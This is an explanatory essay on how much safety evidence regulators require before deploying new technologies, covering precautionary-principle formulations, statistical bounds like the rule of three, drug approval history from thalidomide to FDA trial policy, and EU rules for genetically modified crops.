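# How much evidence of safety to require before deploying a new technology

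## What a precautionary evidence threshold is

A firm that develops a new food additive needs authorisation before selling it in the European Union. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explains that European law treats additives, drugs and pesticides as hazardous until the firm has done the scientific work to show otherwise. While the risk to human health remains unclear, officials may authorise the substance only for tests. A lack of safety evidence is therefore enough to keep an additive off the market, even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

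An evidence threshold is a rule that sets what evidence is required, who must produce it and how firm it must be before anyone may use a technology at a given scale. The usual justification is the precautionary principle, a family of principles holding that scientific uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to delay guarding against it. The OECD report *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* cites research that found at least 19 definitions of the principle. It also traces the idea to Swedish and West German environmental laws of 1969 and 1970. Under the Swedish act, authorities could require protective measures or ban an activity because of a risk that was not too remote, without having to demonstrate that the activity would do damage.

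To turn the general idea into a rule, legislators must choose five settings. The first is which harm counts. For the additive it is damage to human health, but it could be the loss of a species or the collapse of a fishery. The second is the burden of proof, the duty to produce the evidence, which can fall on those who want to deploy the technology or on those who want to stop them. The third is the standard of proof, which is how firmly the claim must be established before it decides the matter. The fourth is what the claim is about, which may be the technology itself or its effect on the affected system, meaning the body, ecosystem, climate, institution or society it acts on. A chemist can certify an additive's purity without learning how it affects the people who eat it, and European law requires evidence about that effect. The fifth is what remains prohibited until the claim is established,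 which for the additive is sale but not testing.

### Rio, Wingspread and the European Commission

The most quoted formulation of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, states may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay cost-effective steps to protect the environment.

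In January 1998, 32 scholars, scientists, activists and treaty negotiators from the United States, Canada and Europe met for three days at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation in Wisconsin, to define the precautionary principle. Their statement, published in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens to harm health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It adds that whoever proposes the activity, rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof.

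The European Commission wrote its communication two years later, after EU member governments asked for clear guidelines. The three texts compare as follows on the five settings.

| Setting | United Nations, Rio, 1992 | Science and Environmental Health Network, Wingspread, 1998 | European Commission, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which harm counts | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Dangerous effects on the environment or on human, animal or plant health, beyond the level of protection the EU has chosen |
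| Who must prove | Unspecified | The proponent | The producer, where law requires prior approval; otherwise case by case |
| How firmly | Less than full certainty of harm justifies action | Less than a fully established cause justifies action; no standard for the proponent's proof | "Sufficient certainty" about the risk, with the acceptable level left to politics |
| About what | The threat | The activity's harmlessness and the alternatives to it | The risk, together with the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting |
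| What stays off limits | Nothing in particular | Unspecified | Anything from nothing at all to the whole product, subject to review |

Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, a government may not use scientific uncertainty alone as a reason not to act. A ministry that declines to restrict an industrial solvent may still argue that the likely damage is slight or that the restriction would cost too much, but not only that the science is unsettled. The principle does not require the solvent's maker to prove anything before selling it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* classes this reading of Rio as an argumentative or "meta" principle, one that excludes a certain kind of argument from the debate and leaves the decision itself open.

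The Wingspread participants complained that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims to prove what had hurt them. Their statement instead requires the solvent's maker to provide evidence. It is less clear what that evidence must show. The network's summary of the meeting requires those responsible for an activity to vouch for its "harmlessness", which sounds close to an absolute standard. In *The Precautionary Principle*, a fact sheet from two months later, Raffensperger, Tickner and colleagues (1998) asked proponents to demonstrate that a technology was "safe or necessary" and that no better alternative existed. Because of the "or", a dangerous technology could pass if people needed it badly enough.

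The Commission took a middle position. Officials may invoke the principle only after they have identified a potentially dangerous effect and a scientific evaluation, as complete as possible, has failed to settle the risk. Their measures must be proportionate, must not aim at zero risk, and must take account of the consequences of inaction, though a total ban is sometimes the only adequate response. The Commission refused to make reversing the burden of proof a general rule. It also made precautionary measures provisional but set no fixed end date, so a restriction lasts while the data are inconclusive and the risk looks too high to impose on the public. The EU had already acted this way when it banned exports of British beef to limit the spread of BSE, the cattle disease. The European Court of Justice upheld the ban in 1998, ruling that institutions need not wait until the reality and seriousness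 of a health risk are fully apparent.

The communication gives no numbers. Critics cited by the OECD object that the Commission never set the minimum scientific information needed to trigger the principle, or the acceptable level of risk. That is a serious gap in a threshold, though the Commission would presumably answer that it left the choice open on purpose, because it called the acceptable level of risk an "eminently political" matter.

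Scholars divide statements of the precautionary principle into weak and strong versions. Weak versions, such as the Rio Declaration, the standard example, permit precautionary action under uncertainty. Strong versions require it, usually until the proponent has shown that the technology is safe, and the standard example is the Wingspread Statement. The European Commission's position is weak as a general doctrine but strong for the classes of product that need approval before sale.

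### Why "proof of safety" rarely means certainty

Reversing the burden of proof means that a technology's proponents must establish safety to a certain standard, just as its opponents would otherwise have to establish harm to a certain standard. Critics of this reversal often argue that it would stop every technology, because nobody can prove one safe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this argument as a misconception. The debate should be about how high to set the standard.

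The outcome depends on both who carries the burden of proof and how much proof the law requires. Suppose the evidence makes it 80% likely that a chemical is harmless, and the law requires 95% confidence from whoever carries the burden. If opponents must prove harm, they fail and the chemical stays on sale. If the maker must prove safety, the maker fails and the chemical stays off the market. The side with the burden loses whenever the probability that the chemical is harmless is between 5% and 95%. But if the maker needs only 75% confidence, the chemical passes, so a rule can put the burden on the maker and still be lenient about how much proof it requires.

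Toxicologists already use safety standards that require much less than certainty. To set an acceptable dose for people, they commonly take the dose found acceptable in animal experiments and divide it by 100 to allow for differences between animals and humans. This margin is a default used when knowledge is missing, and regulators are supposed to replace it when they get better information.

Where the burden of proof falls also affects how much evidence is produced. A firm that must show its product is safe has a reason to test it, while a firm whose product is presumed safe until someone proves otherwise may prefer not to. Tickner, Raffensperger and colleagues cite a report by the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, which found that 71% of about 3,000 priority industrial chemicals lacked even minimal screening data. This finding is consistent with the argument about incentives,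 although a campaign group is not a neutral source.

Tickner instead concluded from it that testing chemicals one at a time is slow and costly, and that regulators would do better to ask firms what else they could use. Massachusetts had passed a law like this in 1989. Firms that used large amounts of certain chemicals had to study alternatives every two years, but they didn't have to adopt them, and nobody had to determine a safe level of use. Tickner reports that between 1990 and 1995 the companies cut their total use of toxic chemicals by 20% and their chemical waste by 30%. This before-and-after comparison can't separate the law's effect from other changes in those years, but the law is a working example of a rule that required evidence about substitutes rather than safety.

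### Stating the rule precisely

The economist Alan Randall gave the precautionary principle a general form in 2011. If the evidence of a threat exceeds some level E, and the threat itself exceeds some level T, the remedy should be stronger than some level R. Threat here combines the size of a harm with its likelihood, evidence covers how much we know about either, and remedies range from preventing the damage to adapting to it afterwards. All three levels can be adjusted, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Randall's contribution lies largely in how he connects them. A good remedy both protects people and produces information. The more information a remedy is likely to produce, the less evidence and the smaller a threat we should require before using it, even if we doubt that it will work. On this view, a closely monitored restriction would need less justification than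 a ban that ends all study of the product.

Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, built his 2014 version of the precautionary principle from three parts. The first, the meta-principle, is that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. The second, the "tripod", is a template: if a threat meets a given harm condition under a given knowledge condition, then take a given precaution. The third, proportionality, sets two tests for filling in the template. Consistency requires that the version of the rule used to recommend a precaution does not also recommend against it. Efficiency requires choosing the least costly precaution that passes the consistency test.

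The rule "ban anything that could conceivably cause mass illness or hunger" fails the consistency test when applied to a pesticide. The pesticide could conceivably poison people, so the rule recommends a ban, but a ban could conceivably lead to crop failure, so the rule also recommends against it. Steel's remedy is to fix the safety target first, then choose the least demanding knowledge condition that yields a consistent rule. If we require a plausible mechanism with some data behind it, perhaps only the poisoning qualifies, and the ban stands. But if a lower permitted dose would meet the same target at less cost, the efficiency test favors a dose limit over the ban.

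Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, approached the problem through decision theory. Maximin, an old rule for choosing without probabilities, is to take the option whose worst outcome is best. As a general policy, it gives absurd results. For example, if one option is worth 7 in good conditions and 6 in bad ones, and another is worth 15 and 5, maximin favors the first because its worst outcome is one unit better. But if good conditions have a probability of 99%, the first option is worth 6.99 on average and the second 14.9.

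Gardiner's answer, in 2006, was to limit maximin to cases that meet four conditions, which he drew from John Rawls's work on justice:

- the decision-makers have no reliable way to judge how likely the outcomes are;
- they care relatively little for gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
- the outcomes under consideration are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

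The condition about gains is the hardest for a new technology to meet. A patient with a fatal disease, for example, cares a great deal about what an untested drug might do beyond the guaranteed minimum, because that minimum is death. Gardiner thought climate change was a good candidate for precaution, and that people who disagreed were disputing whether his conditions held there.

Another precautionary rule, and a rival to maximin, is to minimise regret. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson described a dying lake that iron acetate might save, though the chemical would harm animals that drink from the lake. The lake might also recover without treatment, or die despite it. Suppose the lake's death scores −12 and the harm to animals −5. The worst case is −17 if we add the chemical and −12 if we do nothing, so under maximin we should do nothing. Regret is how much worse our choice turns out than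 the better option would have. It is at most 5 if we add the chemical, because the animals might be harmed for no benefit, and at most 7 if we do nothing, because treatment might have saved the lake (−12 against −5). To minimise regret, we should therefore treat the lake. Hansson thought maximin was the properly precautionary rule, but other authors prefer the regret rule because it gives some weight to lost benefits.

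### The charges of paralysis and incoherence

The best-known attack on the precautionary principle is *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), in which the lawyer Cass Sunstein argued that regulators should reject the strong version because it "leads in no direction at all." The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* defines strong versions as those that drop the Rio Declaration's limit to serious or irreversible damage and reverse the burden of proof. Sunstein argued that such a principle forbids every course of action. For example, approving a drug may injure patients, and refusing it leaves them with the disease, so a rule against any possible risk to health forbids both.

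Defenders reply that Sunstein attacked a principle that few people hold. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Randall argues that Sunstein's argument depends on the hidden assumptions that any risk triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are roughly equal. Most versions of the principle apply only to sufficiently serious risks, and in the historical cases that defenders cite, such as asbestos, the risks of acting and not acting were far from equal. The legal scholar Noah Sachs defends the strong version of the principle in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*. He argues that it makes firms research the risks of their products before harm occurs, but doesn't require eliminating all risk or ignore trade-offs.

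These replies work for rules that specify their terms. They work less well for Wingspread as written, because "threats of harm" doesn't specify how serious the harm must be, and a regulator who read it literally enough could face the bind Sunstein described. Sunstein was also right that precautions carry their own risks, which Steel's consistency test in effect takes into account.

Sunstein thought the weak versions avoided paralysis only because they were trivial, since everyone already agrees that action doesn't require absolute proof. Past cases are evidence against this. Raffensperger and colleagues recall that scientists strongly suspected smoking of causing lung cancer long before they had conclusive proof, and that many smokers died in the meantime. Steel reviewed the cases that critics cite as excessive precaution and found that governments had often imposed no regulation at all.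 When they had acted, the measures were mostly narrow and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on American products containing the sweetener saccharin. He concluded that governments systematically err toward delay, because a product's benefits tend to be immediate and go to an influential party, while its harms are uncertain or distant. Steel was defending the principle, though, and a different choice of cases might support a different conclusion.

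Martin Peterson argued more formally against the principle in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006). The paper lists conditions that a reasonable rule of choice ought to satisfy, and proves two theorems to the effect that no version of the principle can satisfy them in decisions that may end in death. Randall objected that the proof assumes a complete list of possible outcomes, a full ranking of how good or bad they are, and at least a relative judgement of how likely they are. He argued that ordinary risk management would be enough with that much knowledge, and that the principle is meant for situations in which we have less. Thomas Boyer-Kassem raised a similar objection in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017). Peterson replied that his theorem assumes nothing about what the decision-maker knows, only that outcomes can in principle be ranked by likelihood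 and desirability.

Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, describes a profession still divided over whether the result is convincing. Peterson's position is milder than his title suggests. He rejects the principle as a rule for making choices but accepts a version of it for beliefs, which says that regulators should prefer beliefs that are likely to protect health, even if those beliefs are somewhat less likely to be true.

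An evidence threshold for food additives is much more limited than a rule for every potentially fatal decision, because it covers one class of product and legislators can weigh the harm of delay when they write it. If Peterson is right, they cannot derive the threshold from the precautionary principle alone and must defend its settings on other grounds, which they would mostly have to do anyway.

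### Two ways to be wrong

Any threshold will sometimes lead to approving a technology that does net harm or refusing one that would have done net good. For a given body of evidence, a stricter threshold means fewer wrong approvals but more wrong refusals, and only better evidence reduces both.

The statistical names for errors cause confusion because the same type of error can lead to a wrong refusal in one test and a wrong approval in another. A significance test begins from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect. A type I error is rejecting a null hypothesis that is true, and a type II error is failing to reject one that is false. In a test of whether a chemical is harmful, the null hypothesis is that it does no damage, so a type I error is a false alarm and leads to a wrong refusal. In a trial of whether a drug works, the null hypothesis is that the drug does nothing, so a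 type I error means declaring a useless drug effective, which leads to a wrong approval.

Several writers on precaution recommend that regulators prefer type I errors to type II errors. They have harm testing in mind, where this advice is cautious, but it would be reckless in drug trials. Similarly, the convention of accepting a 5% chance of a type I error protects patients from useless medicines in drug trials, but in harm tests it limits the risk of wrongly finding a chemical harmful. A small or badly designed harm test will therefore tend to clear the product, since it is likely to find "no significant effect" whether or not an effect exists.

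How much does a clean record prove? Suppose a technology fails with probability p each time we use it, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so np ≈ 3 and

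p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, 300 trials without a failure give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1% on the failure rate. A technology that fails 1% of the time would get through 300 trials without a failure about 4.9% of the time. The bound means that if the true rate were higher than 1%, a record this clean would have been unlikely. It does not mean that the failure rate is 1%, or that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%.

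Rare harms take many trials to rule out. Bounding the failure rate at one in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure, and bounding it at one in a million takes three million. Wide deployment also multiplies any harm the trials missed. A 1% failure rate, which 300 clean trials cannot exclude, would mean 10,000 failures among a million users. This is one reason for staged release, in which each increase in scale depends on evidence from the previous stage. For example, the people in a trial of 3,000 face a risk that results from the first 300 have already bounded.

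The rule also depends on conditions that real tests often don't meet. The trials must resemble later use, and one failure must not make another more likely. The harm must appear during the observation period, so the rule doesn't cover the effects the European Commission described, in which damage surfaces ten or twenty years after exposure. The test must also be repeatable. If the feared event is a single catastrophe, no one can run it 300 times, and the evidence has to take another form, such as physical reasoning or a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

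## New medicines: trials before sale

Drug trials meet the conditions for the rule of three better than most tests do, because doctors can give the same compound to many separate patients and record what happens to each. American drug law at first required much less evidence than such trials provide.

In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and sold the syrup without checking whether it was toxic. More than 100 people died. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required firms to send evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the national regulator, before selling a new drug. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, which it could extend to 180, the firm could start selling, so missing the deadline had the same effect as approving the drug. The Act did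 not require firms to show that a new drug worked.

Thalidomide tested this arrangement. The West German company Grünenthal had sold it as a sedative since 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. In September 1960, the American firm Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, judged the safety data inadequate and repeatedly declared the application incomplete. Each resubmission started a new 60-day period. She later read reports of nerve damage in British patients and asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. In November 1961, after doctors linked thalidomide to missing and malformed limbs in newborns, Grünenthal withdrew it. More than 10,000 children were affected worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, where Merrell had given the tablets to over 1,000 doctors as an experimental drug with hardly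 any supervision.

Senator Estes Kefauver's bill on drug prices and marketing was faltering when the thalidomide story reached the newspapers in July 1962. Congress passed a revised version that October. Under the amendments, a firm must wait for the FDA's approval before selling a new drug, and the FDA supervises trials on people. The firm must also supply "substantial evidence" that the drug works. The law defines this as adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug has the claimed effect.

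Requiring evidence of effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative, but it does bear on safety. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance for companies, explains that all drugs have adverse effects, so judging a drug safe means judging that its benefits outweigh its risks. Regulators therefore need to know a drug's benefits to judge whether it is safe.

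### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company first studies the compound in cells and animals to learn which organs it damages and at what dose. This exposes no person to the compound, but the results may not predict its effects in people. Rats and mice, for instance, largely resist thalidomide's effect on developing limbs, although rabbits do not. The company then submits its data and trial plans to the FDA, which has 30 days to stop the first human trial.

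In phase 1, some 20 to 80 people, usually healthy volunteers, take the drug in rising doses. Researchers measure how the body absorbs, breaks down and excretes it, and which side effects appear as the dose goes up. Phase 2 tests the drug in at most several hundred patients with the disease. It gives a first indication of whether the drug works, at what dose, and which short-term side effects are common. Phase 3 trials are larger, with several hundred to several thousand patients, who are typically assigned at random to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be explained by chance is probably due to the drug.

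If the FDA approves the drug, the number of people taking it can rise from thousands to millions. Doctors and companies report suspected side effects, researchers search medical records, and the FDA can require further studies. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, treats this system as a typical use of the precautionary principle. Developers carry the burden of proof, and monitoring continues after the drug goes on sale because nobody can anticipate every consequence.

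### What 1,500 people can show

The main international standard for how many people should take a new drug before it is sold, and for how long, is ICH E1, a guideline that regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States negotiated in 1994. The European and American editions are the European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995) and the FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995). The guideline covers drugs for long-term treatment of conditions that do not threaten life. It calls for about 1,500 people to have taken the drug in total, including 300 to 600 treated for six months and 100 for a year.

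If none of the 1,500 patients suffers a particular harm, the 95% upper bound on its frequency is 3/1,500, or 1 in 500, by the rule of three. For harms that take a year to appear, only the 100 long-term patients count, so the bound is 3/100, which matches the guideline's figure of 3%. Under the guideline, trials are not expected to characterise harms that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000.

If a drug destroys the liver of one patient in 10,000, the chance of seeing at least one case among 1,500 trial patients is 1 − 0.9999^1,500, or about 14%. If the drug passed its trials and five million people took it, about 500 would lose their livers. Trials that include no pregnant women also can't reveal birth defects like those caused by thalidomide.

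The negotiators asked for more patients when a drug's benefit is small, when healthy people will take it to prevent disease, or when animal studies suggest a delayed harm. They accepted fewer when few people have the disease. The regulators agreed on the science but disagreed about how much of the evidence could wait until after approval. Japan accepted as few as 500 patients because it required monitoring after sale. Europe let firms submit the twelve-month data after approval, while the United States and Japan wanted it before.

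### Rofecoxib

The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was tested in more patients than ICH E1 recommends. About 5,400 arthritis patients took part in eight trials, most for only a few months. The trials showed no clear sign of danger to the heart, and the FDA approved the drug in May 1999. Its selling point was that it should cause fewer stomach ulcers and bleeds than older painkillers.

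Merck tested that claim in a trial called VIGOR, which Bombardier and colleagues published in 2000. They assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to rofecoxib or to naproxen, an older drug, and followed them for a median of nine months. Serious stomach and gut complications were about half as frequent with rofecoxib, but 0.4% of the rofecoxib group had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen group. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The trial could not show whether this was right because it had no placebo group. As ICH E1 explains, comparison with an active drug does not directly show how often an event happens without treatment. The journal's editors later complained that the published paper had left out three heart attacks among the rofecoxib patients.

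The answer came from APPROVe, a trial that tested whether rofecoxib would stop bowel polyps returning over three years. The 2,586 participants, who had all had polyps before, took either the drug or a placebo. Bresalier and colleagues reported in 2005 that 46 people on rofecoxib had heart attacks, strokes or other clotting events, a rate of 1.50 per 100 patients per year, compared with 26 people on the placebo, or 0.78 per 100. Merck had withdrawn the drug in September 2004, after some 80 million people had taken it. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

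The two rates differ by about one extra event a year for every 140 patients, so this was not the kind of rare harm that ICH E1 leaves to later monitoring. It went undetected because heart attacks are common even without the drug. The rule of three works for a harm that would not otherwise occur, because a single case is then enough to raise suspicion. But 100 patients followed for a year would have had one or two events on rofecoxib and perhaps one without it. Researchers need about 3,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.78% to 1.50% in a year. ICH E1 calls for larger trials where a drug may add to an illness that is already frequent, but only if somebody suspects this in advance.

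### The cost of waiting

Patients injured by a bad drug can often be identified, but those who die because a good drug arrived late usually can't. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, describes this second group as buried in an "invisible graveyard". It argues that the FDA therefore has an incentive to be too strict, because newspapers report its wrong approvals but rarely its wrong refusals.

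Research on such losses began about a decade after the 1962 amendments. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the United States with Britain in 1973 and found that many useful medicines had reached British patients first, a delay that became known as the drug lag. The economist Sam Peltzman, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), calculated that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen from about 40 before the amendments to about 16 after them, and concluded that the law cost patients more than it saved them. However, drug innovation slowed in other countries too. In 1978, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas found that new drugs per unit of research spending had dropped about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain during the 1960s. Regulation probably explains some, but not all, of the American decline.

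One of Wardell's own examples shows how hard it is to weigh the benefits and harms of delaying a drug. He estimated that practolol, a heart drug available in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Practolol then turned out to cause severe damage to the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s. Related drugs later proved to save lives after heart attacks without causing this damage. The delay therefore spared American patients the harm from practolol, but it also kept them from benefiting sooner from other drugs in its class.

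A 1992 law let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, which shortened its reviews. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Even when they attributed all the harm from drugs that companies later withdrew to the faster reviews, they estimated a loss of about 56,000 years. These gains came mostly from officials reading the evidence sooner, so they don't show that the FDA should have asked for less of it.

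By convention, a trial may have at most a 2.5% chance of making a useless drug appear effective. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) examined whether that limit suits every disease. They assumed that a new drug is equally likely to work or to have only side effects. On a scale where death is 1, they set the harm of approving a useless drug at 0.07 per patient, their estimate of the average harm from medical treatment. They set the harm of rejecting an effective drug equal to the severity of the disease, which they calculated from American data on deaths and disability. They also counted the harm to trial participants and the delay that a larger trial causes, and found the trial size and threshold with the lowest expected harm.

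| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving a useless drug | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.86% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.64% | 1,300 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.05% | 1,845 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.25% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.32% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.22% | 2,414 |

*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates, for each disease, the best threshold for the chance of approving an ineffective drug. For pancreatic cancer, refusing a good drug does about ten times as much harm per patient as approving a useless one, so the best threshold is loose. The conventional 2.5% was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases studied and too lenient for the other five. The published version puts the best threshold at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer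 and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. FEE cited the working paper to support the view that the FDA is far too conservative, which is only part of what the paper found.

The results depend heavily on the inputs. Severity is averaged over everyone who has the disease, so prostate cancer scores low even though its advanced form is deadly. The assumption that a candidate drug is as likely to work as not matters even more. Under that assumption, about 22% of the pancreatic cancer drugs that passed would be useless. If only one candidate in ten worked and the threshold stayed the same, about 72% would be. The method would then choose a stricter threshold, but someone has to supply the odds. These doubts weaken the exact percentages more than they weaken the argument for matching the threshold to the disease.

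### Accelerated approval and the single trial

The FDA already relaxes its requirements for drugs that treat serious diseases, mainly by changing what a company has to prove. BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* dates one such route, accelerated approval, to 1992. Under it, a company can rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour size that is reasonably likely to predict whether patients will live longer or feel better. The company can sell the drug while a further trial checks the prediction. The law still requires substantial evidence, but of the drug's effect on the surrogate.

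This only works if the later trial happens and the regulator acts on it. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a hormone injection for women at risk of premature birth. A confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women had failed to show a benefit by 2019, but the FDA did not withdraw approval until 2023. Meanwhile, Congress gave the agency power to require the confirmatory trial to be under way before approval.

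Another dispute is over how many trials are needed for substantial evidence. For decades the usual answer was two. According to Eyewire's *FDA officially shifts to one trial standard for new drug approvals*, this expectation dates from the 1960s and was meant to guard against lucky results. A useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial at the 2.5% threshold and a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two. If one candidate in ten works, and each trial detects a working drug 90% of the time, about 20% of the drugs that pass a single trial are useless, compared with under 1% of those that pass two. But requiring a second trial also raises the share of working drugs that fail from 10% to 19%, and the trial takes time and money.

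Since 1997, the law has let the FDA accept one trial together with confirmatory evidence, and the agency has increasingly done so. BioPharma Dive reported that more than half of the 49 new medicines approved in 2020 had only one pivotal trial, meaning a trial that serves as the main basis for approval. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that approvals since 2017 had most often had one supporting study.

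In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and its head of biological products, Vinay Prasad, announced that the agency would by default require one pivotal trial for approval instead of two. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) lists evidence that could replace the second trial, including animal studies, knowledge of the drug's mechanism and data on similar drugs. They put the cost of a pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million and argued that two badly designed trials offer only "false assurance", as quoted in European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals*. In the same article, Deva Puranam, an industry adviser, replied that outlier results would now pass for breakthroughs.

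Prasad left in April and Makary in May. The FDA set out a more formal position in draft guidance in June, which treats a single trial as a routine way to show that a drug works, but only if the trial is highly persuasive or has strong support from related trials. The FDA warns that one trial at the 2.5% threshold may not be enough if there was little prior reason to expect the drug to work. Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised "substantial Evidence" Draft Guidance* points out that the draft does not make a single trial the default. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in Mondaq's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness*, thinks the FDA may still have to justify demanding a second trial as a result of the draft.

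In July the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, wrote that two earlier articles by Makary and Prasad were not FDA policy, though these articles were about other subjects (BioSpace, *FDA disavows Makary, Prasad's papers as lawmaker blasts 'shoot-from-the-hip' policymaking*). Diamantas has since resigned too. Bascom and Cooper (2026) reported in December, in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*, that Sara Brenner would be the third person to lead the agency that year. The draft is not binding, and the final version may differ.

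The argument is mostly about effectiveness, but dropping a trial also means that fewer patients are studied for side effects. A single trial can provide strong statistical evidence of a large benefit and still be too small or too short to reveal a harm like rofecoxib's, unless the FDA separately requires enough patients and a long enough follow-up.

### Why the threshold works for medicines

A drug acts on the human body, which changes little between a trial and the drug's sale. Bodies differ from person to person but share most of their biology, so what happens to 3,000 patients is a fair guide to what will happen to the next 3,000. The product stays the same too, since a company cannot sell a different molecule under the same approval. Because one patient's reaction rarely affects another's, researchers can compare people who take the drug with people who don't, and can count each patient's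 result as separate evidence.

The harm from a mistake during testing is also limited. Volunteers can die in a drug trial, but they have agreed to take part, they are few, and researchers can stop giving the drug. After approval, the regulator can still withdraw the drug to prevent further injuries. Companies pay for trials because a patent lets them recover the expense, and researchers can measure a drug's benefit by comparing it with the existing treatment, or with no treatment if none exists. Testing AI the way drugs are tested would require some counterpart to these conditions.

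Antibiotics are a partial exception. A trial can show that an antibiotic cures the people who take it, but each use also favours resistant bacteria, which can spread to people who never took the drug. Comparing treated patients with untreated ones will not measure that harm, however many patients the company enrols.

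## Genetically modified crops and gene drives

Like antibiotics, a genetically modified (GM) crop can affect people who never chose to use it. Scientists make these crops by changing a plant's DNA in the laboratory, often by adding a gene from another species. Much GM maize, for example, carries a bacterial gene for a protein that kills caterpillars. Wind can blow its pollen into a neighbour's field, and the gene may persist there after the company stops selling the seed.

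### The step-by-step rule

The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) applies a "step by step" principle to the release of genetically modified organisms. Developers may reduce containment and expand releases only gradually, and only if the results of each step indicate that the next is acceptable for health and the environment.

A crop starts in a laboratory or greenhouse, under separate rules. Before a field trial, the developer must assess the risks to people and the environment, and send the national authority the assessment, details of the plant and site, a monitoring plan and an emergency plan. The authority has 90 days to reply, not counting time spent waiting for further information. The developer may not plant anything without written consent, even if the authority misses the deadline. Under the American drug law of 1938, by contrast, a drug could go on sale if the regulator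 missed its deadline. After the trial, the developer must report its findings on any risks.

Before selling the crop, the developer must test it satisfactorily in the field, in ecosystems that its use could affect. The application includes the trial results, a new risk assessment, proposed labels and a plan for monitoring after sale. If the national authority supports approval, other member states and the European Commission have 60 days to object. If an objection remains, the decision goes to a committee of national representatives. Consent lasts at most ten years, and renewal requires the monitoring results. A government may still provisionally ban an approved crop on its own territory if new information gives it detailed grounds for considering the crop a risk.

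According to the directive's preamble, an authority should consent only once it is satisfied that the release "will be safe". The main articles set no minimum number of trials, sites or seasons, whereas the drug guideline ICH E1 gives a figure of 1,500 patients. Two officials could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same application without either breaking the rule.

### The moratorium and the trade ruling

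The directive replaced a 1990 law. According to the Ecologic Institute, a research organisation, the revision began in a closed circle of industrial policymakers who thought the old law was hurting European competitiveness, but it produced much stricter rules. During the revision, the EU stopped authorising new GM crops after October 1998, and in June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing. This moratorium was never formally adopted, and it ended in May 2004, when the Commission authorised imports of a GM sweetcorn.

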